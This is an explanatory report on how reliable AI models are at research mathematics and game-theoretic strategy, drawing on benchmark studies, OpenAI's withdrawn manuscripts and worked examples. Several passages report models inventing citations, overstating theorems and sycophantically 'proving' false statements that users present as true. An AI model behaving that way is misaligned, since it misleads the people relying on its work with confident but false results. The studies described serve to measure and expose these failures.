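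About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 58% have only an informal proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, confirmed in a public post that the company had withdrawn the three manuscripts affected by the sign error. The company also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired a proof or corrected a claim, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation. Leech and colleagues, who link to the repository's history of changes, consider repairs of this kind normal in frontier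 mathematics.

It is less clear who caught the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. The Infobae article, dated November 29, still puts the number of withdrawn manuscripts at three.

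Three withdrawals and 14 revisions amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts. This figure counts only the problems that somebody has found and OpenAI has acted on, so it is not an error rate. A manuscript that no specialist has read counts the same as one that three specialists have approved.

Outside readers have examined little of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the half or more that have no Lean proof. His view is an informed guess, but he has no stake in the release and there is little better evidence for now.

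### Why no single rate exists

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how difficult the problems are. In October, GPT-6 Astra gave passing answers to seven of ten First Proof problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), published the month before, it solved two of 68 open Erdős problems (3%). Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems for interest and difficulty, and allowed each of the five models they tested $300 per problem. The other four models solved none.

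The two tests differ in more than difficulty. First Proof's problems have known proofs of limited length, while nobody knows whether the Erdős problems have short proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom also required proofs in Lean, so a correct informal argument that the model could not formalise would have counted as a failure.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts and the computing budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that with more of both, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, some of them in only one of three tries. Astra may therefore fail a problem it can solve if it is asked only once. Epoch AI found a similar gap on fifteen hard final-answer problems from a student tournament. GPT-5 solved fourteen of them (93%) at least once but averaged 78% over repeated attempts, which is closer to what a person who asks once should expect.

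Companies also choose which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI did disclose that it tried about 4,000 problems for its October release. If it fully solved 63% of the 372 it published, that is about 234, or 6% of those it tried. Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 with a success rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. None of these percentages measures how often a finished proof is correct. Calculating that would require a verdict on every proof the model completed, including those OpenAI left out. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

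*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws research conjectures at random to prevent anyone from picking the ones that suit the model. A language model then grades the proofs. Its instructions are to mark a proof of a weaker or different statement as invalid, and to check the argument even if a later paper has settled the conjecture. Random sampling removes one source of bias, but the measured rate of correct proofs still depends on how well the grader spots errors.

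### What to expect from an ordinary question

These studies didn't test the questions most people ask, such as homework exercises or questions about loan repayments. Those are far easier than anything in First Proof, and the success rate is probably higher. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best when a problem closely resembled results already in the literature, as most textbook exercises do. How much higher the success rate is can't be estimated from their data. An unusual variation on a familiar exercise is riskier, because the model may reproduce the familiar solution.

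For a hard question with no standard solution, the First Proof results are the best available guide if the user has the same model and settings. Astra scored seven out of ten at its highest reasoning setting. A user with a free account, an older model or a quick-reply mode should expect worse results, perhaps much worse.

Ten problems is also a small sample. If they had been drawn at random from all problems of that kind, seven passes would give a standard 95% interval of about 35% to 93% for the true success rate. They were not drawn at random, so the real uncertainty is greater. It would be reasonable to treat an unchecked proof of something hard as having a roughly even chance of being correct, somewhat higher or lower depending on the model.

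A proof is only slightly more likely to be correct if you find it convincing. The Erdős study shows that a model's approval of its own answer to a hard question does not establish that the answer is correct either.

That study also shows why a user should check which question the model answered. Most of the technically correct answers addressed something other than what Erdős meant, and specialists were needed to notice. With an everyday question, often only the person asking can notice such a mismatch. A saver who asks which of two pensions pays more may get a correct calculation that assumes she will retire at 65, when she plans to stop work at 60.

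## What errors do they contain?

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) identifies four recurring faults in models' failed answers to the ten research problems of the February round. A model might invent a citation, rest its argument on an unsupported claim, prove something other than what the problem asked, or get each part of an argument right without checking that the parts fit together. The analysis is based on comments in *First Proof* (2026), where Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues also published their own solutions to the problems.

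The researchers then looked for invented citations and unsupported claims in new proofs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range model, wrote eight proofs for three of the problems, and all eight were wrong. A program found 22 citations in them and matched 16 to real papers. The researchers could not confirm that any of the other six was invented. But each proof relied on at least one important claim that the model had not justified.

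These counts are weak evidence of how common each fault is in general, because the sample is tiny and only one reader judged it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think invented citations were the bigger problem in the stronger models that First Proof tested. They can't tell whether that difference comes from the models or from their own choice of problems. The study is more useful as a list of things that go wrong, and other graders have since reported missing cases and slips in long calculations.

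### Claims with nothing behind them

A false premise often comes with a phrase such as "it is well known". For example, a model might give this proof that there are infinitely many primes: "It is well known that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula takes infinitely many values, so there are infinitely many primes." The conclusion is true, and the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

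One First Proof problem was to determine whether two probability distributions assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer was no. The model's proof relied on the claim that one of them shares its probability-zero events with a simpler distribution, presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The deduction from this claim was valid, but the answer was wrong because the claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the problem. The proof contained no citations. One of the Gemini Flash proofs contained the same false claim.

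A model misquotes a theorem when it cites a real result but states a stronger one than was proved. For example, Chebyshev proved that there is always a prime between a whole number greater than 1 and its double. A proof might cite him for the claim that any ten consecutive whole numbers include a prime. The citation would look proper, but the claim is false because there are no primes from 114 to 126.

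Models also cite results that don't exist. On a First Proof problem in algebraic topology, several attempts attributed made-up lemmas to a real paper, and one attempt seems to have invented a whole paper. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some answers in the June round cited papers that do not contain the claimed results, even though the harnesses ran citation checks. Automatic citation checks can be crude. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's program matched one genuine citation to a paper on gravitational waves because both had an author with the same surname.

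An error is harder to spot when the proof uses a real theorem but leaves out one of its conditions. For example, if one number is smaller than another, its square is smaller too, provided that neither number is negative. Without that condition, −5 < 3 would give 25 < 9, which is false.

Koren gives an example from the theory of incentives. A method called peer prediction rewards people for honest reports by comparing each report with somebody else's. It works only if one person's private information helps to predict the other's report. In one of Koren's runs, the model proposed using peer prediction to make teachers grade honestly, but its scoring formula did not depend on what the teacher knew about the students, so a teacher who always reported the same thing would have done at least as well as an honest one. A reviewing step in Koren's system caught the mistake and rejected the proposal.

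Searching for telltale phrases finds only some of these faults. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's second program looked for wording such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a language model whether the claim had any support. All five claims that the program flagged and the model confirmed as unsupported were real gaps, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs applied a genuine theorem or formula where it does not hold, and no telltale phrase marked the error.

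### Arguments with a hole in them

A missing case in a proof is easy to overlook because every step that is written down can be true. For example, a proof that x² is never smaller than x might cover two cases. If x is 1 or more, multiplying it by itself cannot make it smaller. If x is 0 or negative, x² is at least 0 and x is at most 0. Both cases are argued correctly, but the proof leaves out the numbers between 0 and 1, where the claim fails (the square of ½ is ¼).

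A circular argument assumes what it should prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An attempted proof might take an even number n, choose a prime p for which n − p is also prime, and write n = p + (n − p). But the claim that such a p always exists is the conjecture itself. One of the Gemini Flash proofs had a similar flaw. The problem asked whether a suitable choice of function always exists. The model answered no, but at the decisive step it assumed that no choice could work.

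An argument can be wrong even when each of its parts is right. Suppose five people sit at a round table and each wears red or blue. Any two neighbours can wear different colours, but the five pairs of neighbours can't all differ at once. On a First Proof problem in geometry, the model showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the smoothed pieces fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, said that a proof with this kind of gap looks complete.

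Other errors are slips in calculation. In a long calculation, a model might turn −2(x − 3) into −2x − 6 instead of −2x + 6, and every later line then follows correctly from the wrong one. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, lists decisive mistakes in the middle of dull calculations among the typical faults of current models. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts also went wrong because of a sign error.

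Finally, a model can prove an easier statement than the one it was asked to prove. For example, it might be asked to show that the first player in a game can always win, but show only that she wins if her opponent makes the obvious reply. The proof may be flawless, but it doesn't cover the other replies. On one First Proof problem, some attempts replaced the special polynomials in the question with a more familiar family, which gave a problem that mathematicians had already solved. The same mismatch can arise when a model translates a statement into Lean or chooses the goal of a decision problem.

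### A false proof in full

Suppose three dice, A, B and C, have unusual numbers on their faces. Two players each roll one die, and the higher number wins. A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not. A user asks a model to prove that A therefore beats C more often than not, and receives this proof:

1. Let a, b and c be the average rolls of dice A, B and C.
2. It is a standard fact that, of two dice, the one that wins more often has the higher average, and vice versa.
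3. Since A beats B more often than not, a > b. Since B beats C more often than not, b > c.
4. Now a − c = (a − b) + (b − c). Both brackets are positive, so their sum is positive, and therefore a > c.
5. By the standard fact again, A beats C more often than not. This completes the proof.

The proof defines its symbols, the algebra is right, and the conclusion sounds like common sense. A cautious reader who tested line 2 on an ordinary die and a copy with 1 added to every face would find that it holds.

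But the conclusion is false. Put the numbers 2, 4 and 9 on die A, each on two faces. Put 1, 6 and 8 on B, and 3, 5 and 7 on C, in the same way. Each pair of dice then has nine equally likely results:

- A beats B in five of the nine. Its 2 and its 4 each beat the 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's numbers.
- B beats C in five of the nine. Its 6 beats 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three of C's numbers.
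- C beats A in five of the nine. Its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and its 7 each beat both 2 and 4.

The error is in line 2, which uses a false claim as a premise. All three dice average 5, yet A beats B more often than not. Every other line follows correctly.

The proof justifies line 4, which nobody would doubt, in more detail than line 2, on which the whole argument depends. Referees in First Proof's June round repeatedly found this pattern. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the answers tended to be meticulous on routine parts and cursory on the hardest steps, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments".

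### Proofs of false statements

The dice statement is false, so the right reply would have been a counterexample. A sycophantic proof is a "proof" of a false statement that a model writes because the user presented the statement as true.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often this happens. They collected more than 600 problems from school competitions held in 2025, so that the solutions would not be in most models' training data. GPT-5-mini used the correct solution to turn each problem into a false but plausible statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then improved the wording of the statements and discarded any that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504.

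Some of the changes were tiny. One problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad was to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. Other altered problems gave a wrong number as the answer, or required a counterexample that does not exist or a winning strategy from a losing position in a game.

GPT-5-mini also graded the replies, by majority vote over three attempts. It sorted them into four groups:

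- The model disproved the false statement and recovered the true theorem.
- It recovered the true theorem but did not disprove the false statement.
- It recognised that the statement was false but did not recover the true theorem.
- It "proved" the false statement.

Only the last group counts as sycophantic. The grader's labels matched human labels on 95% of 250 sampled replies. Its task was easier than ordinary proof grading because it was told beforehand that the statement was false.

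| Model | Solved the original problem | "Proved" the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | 46.8% | 43.4% |
| o4-mini | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 55.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |

Better problem solvers tended to be less sycophantic, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had the worst rate despite solving almost half of the original problems. Models also tended to go along with false statements more often when they could not solve the original problem. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. Most of the other models showed a similar gap.

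The rates rose by up to 15.6 percentage points when the researchers made it look as though the model had proposed the false theorem itself. People who ask a chatbot to suggest a new theorem and then prove it could run into the same problem.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, includes experts' comments on replies to two false statements. One statement concerned the lowest-weight way to connect all the points of a network. An expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 no marks for a proof that used made-up facts or missed some of the cases. GPT-5 Pro correctly labelled the statement false but then "proved" a different false one. The other statement was in algebra, and o3-deep-research's reply contained everything needed to refute it but concluded that it was true.

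### What reduced the problem

Petrov and colleagues first tried telling models to check whether a statement was correct before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, with its rate falling by 34.1 points to about 36%. However, most of the gains came from replies in which the model proved the true theorem without saying that the user's version was false. A mathematician would notice the switch, but a user who can't follow the proof might believe the model had proved the original statement.

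Having Qwen3-4B repeatedly check and revise its own work lowered its rate of sycophantic replies from 55.6% to 43.1%. Letting a model pick the best of its own four replies reduced the rate less, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points for the two models tested, because it often chose a sycophantic reply over a truthful one. Choosing among 16 replies by the model's stated confidence made little difference. Extra training on about 13,000 examples, most of them false statements paired with good replies, lowered Qwen3-4B's rate only to 51.0%.

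A test that contains only false statements can be misleading, because a model that calls everything false gets full marks. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, later trained a small model to tell true statements from false ones, and its score on such a test rose from 40% to 87%. On a set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the trained model rejected 79% of the false ones, up from 38%, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones. If half of a user's conjectures are false, one that this model rejects has only about a 61% chance of being false.

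### Newer models and conjectures of your own

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a harder version of the test, with 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. The MathArena team made them by, for example, reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the source paper had disproved. A model failed if it claimed to have a proof, and passed if it called the statement false or admitted that it could not prove it.

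GPT-5.5 gave supposed proofs of 28% of the false statements, GPT-5.4 of 62%, Gemini 3.1 Pro of 84%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro of 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 of more than 95%. Skill at mathematics evidently does not prevent sycophantic proofs, since GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is encouraging, and models released since May, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better still. But results differ so much between companies that a good result for one model is almost no evidence of how another will do.

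Sycophantic proofs are a small risk when you give a model textbook exercises, because nearly all textbook statements are true. Your own conjectures are much more likely to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model offers proofs of 70% of true statements and 62% of false ones. If 99% of the exercises in a book are true, an exercise the model claims to prove is still about 99% likely to be true. If only half of your conjectures are true, a conjecture it claims to prove is 53% likely to be true. If the model offered proofs of only 28% of false statements, that probability would rise to 71%.

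It may be reasonable to assume that half of conjectures are false, even when they come from professional mathematicians. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and asked them to "prove or refute" each one. The models offered counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and left 75 unresolved. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, but no expert checked them.

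Some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture was loosely worded. One was a network with a single point, which the people who made the conjecture had probably never meant to include. Such a reply can still help a user state the conjecture properly. The results also show that models often offer refutations when the request allows for them. The study did not test the same conjectures with requests that asked only for a proof, so it can't show how many sycophantic proofs the neutral wording prevented.

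### How the errors differ from people's

Experience with students' mistakes helps less than one might expect in spotting a model's mistakes. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that students are "definitely not trying to make errors", whereas "the models are not very honest". Howlett's examples include citing a published result as though it were stronger than it is. Training can reward overstatements that a grader misses, so this need not involve any intention to deceive.

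Abouzaid told Howlett that the first round had shown how hard it is to check the models' answers. A grader is tempted to think that "no human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake". A student who uses advanced terms correctly usually understands the basics too, but a model can use them correctly and still make an elementary mistake, so the grader has to check steps that would normally be safe to skip. These are two mathematicians' impressions, and neither compared the two kinds of error systematically.

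Human papers also contain many errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a collection of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 recorded mathematical defects. Almost a third of the defects are overclaims, in which a paper claims more than it shows. Other defects match faults found in model-written proofs. For example, one preprint presents a formula as exact although it holds only in a limit, and another cites results too weak to support its conclusion. We can't use the collection to estimate an error rate for human mathematicians, because it is mostly from one field and includes preprints from late 2025, whose authors may have used AI.

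An error in a model's paper does not necessarily make its main result wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, a checking system that runs on language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

The larger difference is that the existence of a proof can be weaker evidence that a statement is true when the proof comes from a model. A mathematician who cannot prove a statement usually has no proof to publish, and one who publishes a bad proof risks their reputation. Some models offer proofs of most of the false statements they are given. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology explains that journal reviewers could once leave accuracy largely to authors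 and concentrate on whether a paper was interesting. AI-assisted manuscripts would need much closer checking, and reviewers may not do it.

Human authors can usually explain a doubtful step and often repair it, as Wiles did. A model can also attempt a repair, but someone then has to check the new version from the beginning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes GPT-6 Pro's draft proof of a 2022 conjecture. OSVerify found a major error and GPT-6 Pro repaired it, but the new version contained another error that invalidated the proof.

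## Can a model find the best strategy in a game?

A model asked for the best strategy in a game has up to four tasks. It must turn the situation into a game with definite options and payoffs, and compute an equilibrium of that game. If it is also playing, it must make good moves as the game goes on. If it calls a strategy optimal, it must prove that no other strategy does better. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model can perfectly solve a game that doesn't match the user's situation.

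### Turning a story into a game

A complete description of a game lists the players, what each can do, what each knows when choosing, and how much each outcome is worth to each of them. A game told as a story usually leaves some of this out. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to play the head of a startup facing a dominant rival. The two companies choose at the same time between a luxury product and an affordable one. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both make the same choice. The rival wants to push the startup out of business.

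The story gives the startup's payoffs but not the rival's. If the rival cares only about keeping the startup's earnings down, the game is zero-sum and the startup should choose luxury with probability 60%. It then expects $6 million whatever the rival does, because 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 both equal 6. But if a luxury launch would cost the rival so much that it would never try one, the startup should choose luxury and collect $10 million.

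Gemini 2.5 Pro drew up the right payoff table and identified the rival's goal of leaving the startup with nothing. It then predicted that the rival would expect the startup to go for the $15 million and would choose affordable to block it, so it recommended that the startup choose luxury. This argument stops at an arbitrary point. A rival who follows it one step further will also choose luxury, and the startup will get nothing.

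Mistakes about what each player knows can be even more damaging. If a model treats rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the second player sees the first player's move, the second player wins every round. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a story into a game tree, a diagram of every possible sequence of moves. The system has a separate step for working out what each player can observe.

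A model can also misread payoffs that the user stated correctly. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and three years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Ong swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules, so a player who followed the payoffs would swap moves too. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly noted that mutual cooperation now meant three years each and mutual defection one. But it still assumed that a lone defector would go free, so it chose to cooperate.

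### Textbook answers to altered games

The two models Ong tested did worst when the instructions named the game. They cooperated in the first round of every run, with both the usual payoffs and the swapped ones, and in their reasoning they cited tit-for-tat, a famous strategy that starts by cooperating. Ong then removed the game's name and the mention of prisoners, called the actions X and Y, and stated the losses in dollars. When asked to reason first, GPT-4o chose Y in 5% of runs with the usual payoffs and in every run with the swapped ones, as it probably should have, given the payoffs.

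GPT-4o is an old model and Ong ran each condition only 20 times. Still, as a precaution, a user with a payoff table can easily give the actions neutral labels and leave out the name of the game.

Bin Tareaf (2026) altered the ultimatum game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In this game, one player proposes a split of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below roughly a third of the points. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so a player who wanted the most points should have rejected every offer below 40.

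Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is a mistake in this game, though close to how people play the ordinary version. All twelve were open models that ran on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger models may well do better. Irrelevant details also affected the choices models made. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

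Memory doesn't fully explain how well models play games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on tic-tac-toe with the rules reworded to disguise it. For instance, tic-tac-toe is the same game as taking turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, where three numbers that add up to 15 win. The models played about as well as they did with the usual rules, although they often recognised the original game in the milder disguises. A model that recognises a reworded game can safely use what it remembers, because the right moves are the same. Someone whose situation only resembles a famous game faces a greater danger, because different payoffs can make the remembered answer wrong.

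The way a game is described can also affect a model's answer. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios, the GPT-5 models and several others became 15 to 30 percentage points less likely to choose the option that was best for the group as a whole. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

### Checking a claimed solution

Once the payoffs are in a table, a user can check a proposed solution without knowing how the model found it. In the zero-sum game below, each number is what the row player wins and the column player loses.

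| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose a model claims that both players should mix 50/50. The check takes four averages:

- Against a 50/50 column player, Top earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, and Bottom earns 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The row player could therefore get 1 by always playing Top.
- A 50/50 row player earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 against Left, and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 against Right. The proposed row strategy therefore guarantees only 0.

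The difference, 1 − 0 = 1, is the proposal's exploitability, the total the two players could gain by best replies to each other's proposed strategies. If both mix 50/50, the row player earns 0.25 on average. Switching to Top would gain the row player 0.75, and switching to Right would save the column player 0.25. An exploitability above zero means the claim is wrong.

Suppose the model proposes that the row player choose Top with probability 3/7 and Bottom with probability 4/7, while the column player chooses Left with probability 2/7 and Right with probability 5/7.

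- Against this column strategy, Top earns 6/7 − 5/7 = 1/7, and Bottom earns −4/7 + 5/7 = 1/7.
- This row strategy earns 9/7 − 8/7 = 1/7 against Left, and −3/7 + 4/7 = 1/7 against Right.

Both numbers are 1/7, so the exploitability is zero, which proves that both strategies are optimal. The row strategy wins at least 1/7 per round on average against any column strategy, and the column strategy limits the row player to an average of at most 1/7, so neither player can guarantee a better result. Testing single actions is enough because the average payoff of a mixture always lies between the average payoffs of the actions in it.

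The two strategies are a certificate, extra data that makes the answer easy to verify, so a solution that passes the check is correct even if the model guessed it. But the check proves the solution only for the payoffs in the table. If the 3 should have been a 2, the row player's best plan would be the 50/50 mix after all, and the game would be worth 0. A user should check that every payoff is right before checking the solution.

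In games where players take turns and see everything, a proof that a strategy wins must cover every reply the opponent could make. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by making each pair of turns add up to four, for example by taking three after the opponent takes one. Whatever the opponent does, the pile then shrinks from 20 to 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, and the second player takes the last match. The strategy depends on the exact rules. If players may take up to four matches, the opponent can take four at once, so each pair of turns must add up to five instead. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* reports that models sometimes fail even at Nim, the family of games that includes this one.

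### Solving a table of numbers

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exploitability to test whether a model could solve games it had never seen. A program filled payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, and Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), had to propose a strategy for each player. The researchers divided the exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs and counted a result below 0.10 as a success. The 50/50 proposal above scores exactly 0.10, so it would just fail.

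The model had four attempts at each of 50 games per size, and only the best attempt counted.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The single action with the least bad worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |
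| Ordinary solver | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the action with the least bad worst case only requires comparing numbers, and it beat the untrained model at every game size. This method works fairly often because many small random games have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. The "best of four" rule also overstates how well the model would do in practice, since a user would not know which attempt was best. On its first attempt, the untrained model solved none of the 5×5 games.

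Nie and colleagues say that the same model solves famous textbook games perfectly, and they conclude that it recalls those answers instead of computing them. They give no table of results for the textbook games, so the size of the drop from textbook to random games is less certain than the low scores on the random ones. Some failures may also have been formatting errors, because the scoring program marked any answer it couldn't read as wrong.

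The study shows little about frontier models. Qwen3.5-9B is small, and a few hours of extra training raised its score on 5×5 games from 2% to 61%. The trained model solved about 95% of 12×12 games made by padding 3×3 games with actions nobody should choose, but only about 1% of dense 12×12 games.

The last row of the table is the most useful to someone with a real game to solve. The solver uses linear programming, a standard method available in free software. A chatbot that can run code can call such a solver, and the user can check the result using the averages above.

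### Playing against perfect opponents

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. A program generated 50 new two-player betting games with hidden cards, similar to poker, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches. The gap between the best and worst models was widest in games where the right move depended on what would happen later in the deal.

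The researchers solved 27 of the games, 26 exactly and one with a negligible error. Ten of the models played against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In a separate analysis of tournament decisions, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's moves were as good as the best available move, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal.

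These results are impressive, but a model can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one itself. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will break even on average against an opponent who picks each move at random a third of the time.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested this by giving each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium strategy chooses randomly between actions. They conclude that no model randomized as the equilibrium does. The strongest almost always gave the action that the equilibrium plays more often, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these points.

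The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for some models than for others. On a scale where 0 means no detectable difference from the equilibrium's probabilities, Astra scored 0.19, a clear difference. GPT-5.4 scored 0.07, which could be chance. Several Google models ran with a fixed random seed, which made them repeat their answers, so we can't tell from their ten answers whether they would otherwise have varied.

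In these games, a model would lose little through this habit. If it played perfectly everywhere else, an opponent who knew exactly how it behaved at these points could gain about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures come only from games small enough to solve. In rock-paper-scissors, a model with the same habit could lose its whole stake every round.

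Yang and Zhang had found the problem in its simplest form a year earlier. When they asked models to answer "1" with probability 49% and "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a betting game with coins, the models worked out the correct mixed strategy but did not follow it.

A user can easily work around this by taking only the probabilities from the model and doing the randomising themselves. To play Top with probability 3/7, the user can write "Top" on three slips of paper and "Bottom" on four, and draw one of the seven before each round. Yang and Zhang also report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right frequencies when told to write code for the random choice.

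### Opponents who make mistakes

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the best possible opponent, but most opponents aren't that good. In the 2×2 game above, the equilibrium row strategy earns only 1/7 per round against someone who always plays Left, while always playing Top would earn 3. Top is the better reply whenever the column player chooses Left more than 2/7 of the time, but a player who always plays Top loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to Right.

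A model can also solve a well-known guessing game correctly and still give losing advice. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. But according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often guess about 33 or 22, which takes only one or two steps of reasoning. If half the players guess each, two thirds of the average is about 18.5, so a player who follows a model's advice to guess 0 will lose.

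Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much it helps to know the opponent's strategy. They had models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the games and had other models play against them. Players who could read the opponent's program won 0.72 chips per game more than players who faced the same programs without seeing them (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). On five solved games, GPT-5.4's replies were about as good as possible when it could read the program, and 81% of the way from the worst reply to the best when it could not.

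Users don't have a real opponent's program, but they often know something about how the opponent behaves, for example that a competitor has matched every price cut for three years. A model can use this only if the user mentions it, and even then it may not act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a gap between what models infer about an opponent and the moves they make. It is worth asking the model both what its recommended strategy guarantees against any opponent and what it would earn against the one described.

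### Why finding can be harder than checking

Many real situations aren't zero-sum, because both sides can gain or lose together. You can still check a proposed equilibrium with simple arithmetic. For each player, you calculate the average payoff of every action against the other player's proposed strategy. In an equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same average payoff, and no unused action has a higher one. If each player has 20 actions, this takes 40 averages.

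Finding the equilibrium is harder because nobody knows in advance which actions the players use in it. Twenty actions can form more than a million sets, so two players with twenty actions each have about a trillion pairs of sets. Once the right pair is known, solving ordinary equations gives the probability of each action. Linear programming avoids this search in zero-sum games, but no comparable shortcut exists for two-player games in general.

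*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) notes that every finite game has an equilibrium, but that the proven limit on the best general algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) adds that random games are often much easier than the worst cases. A model's success on random games may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on more structured ones.

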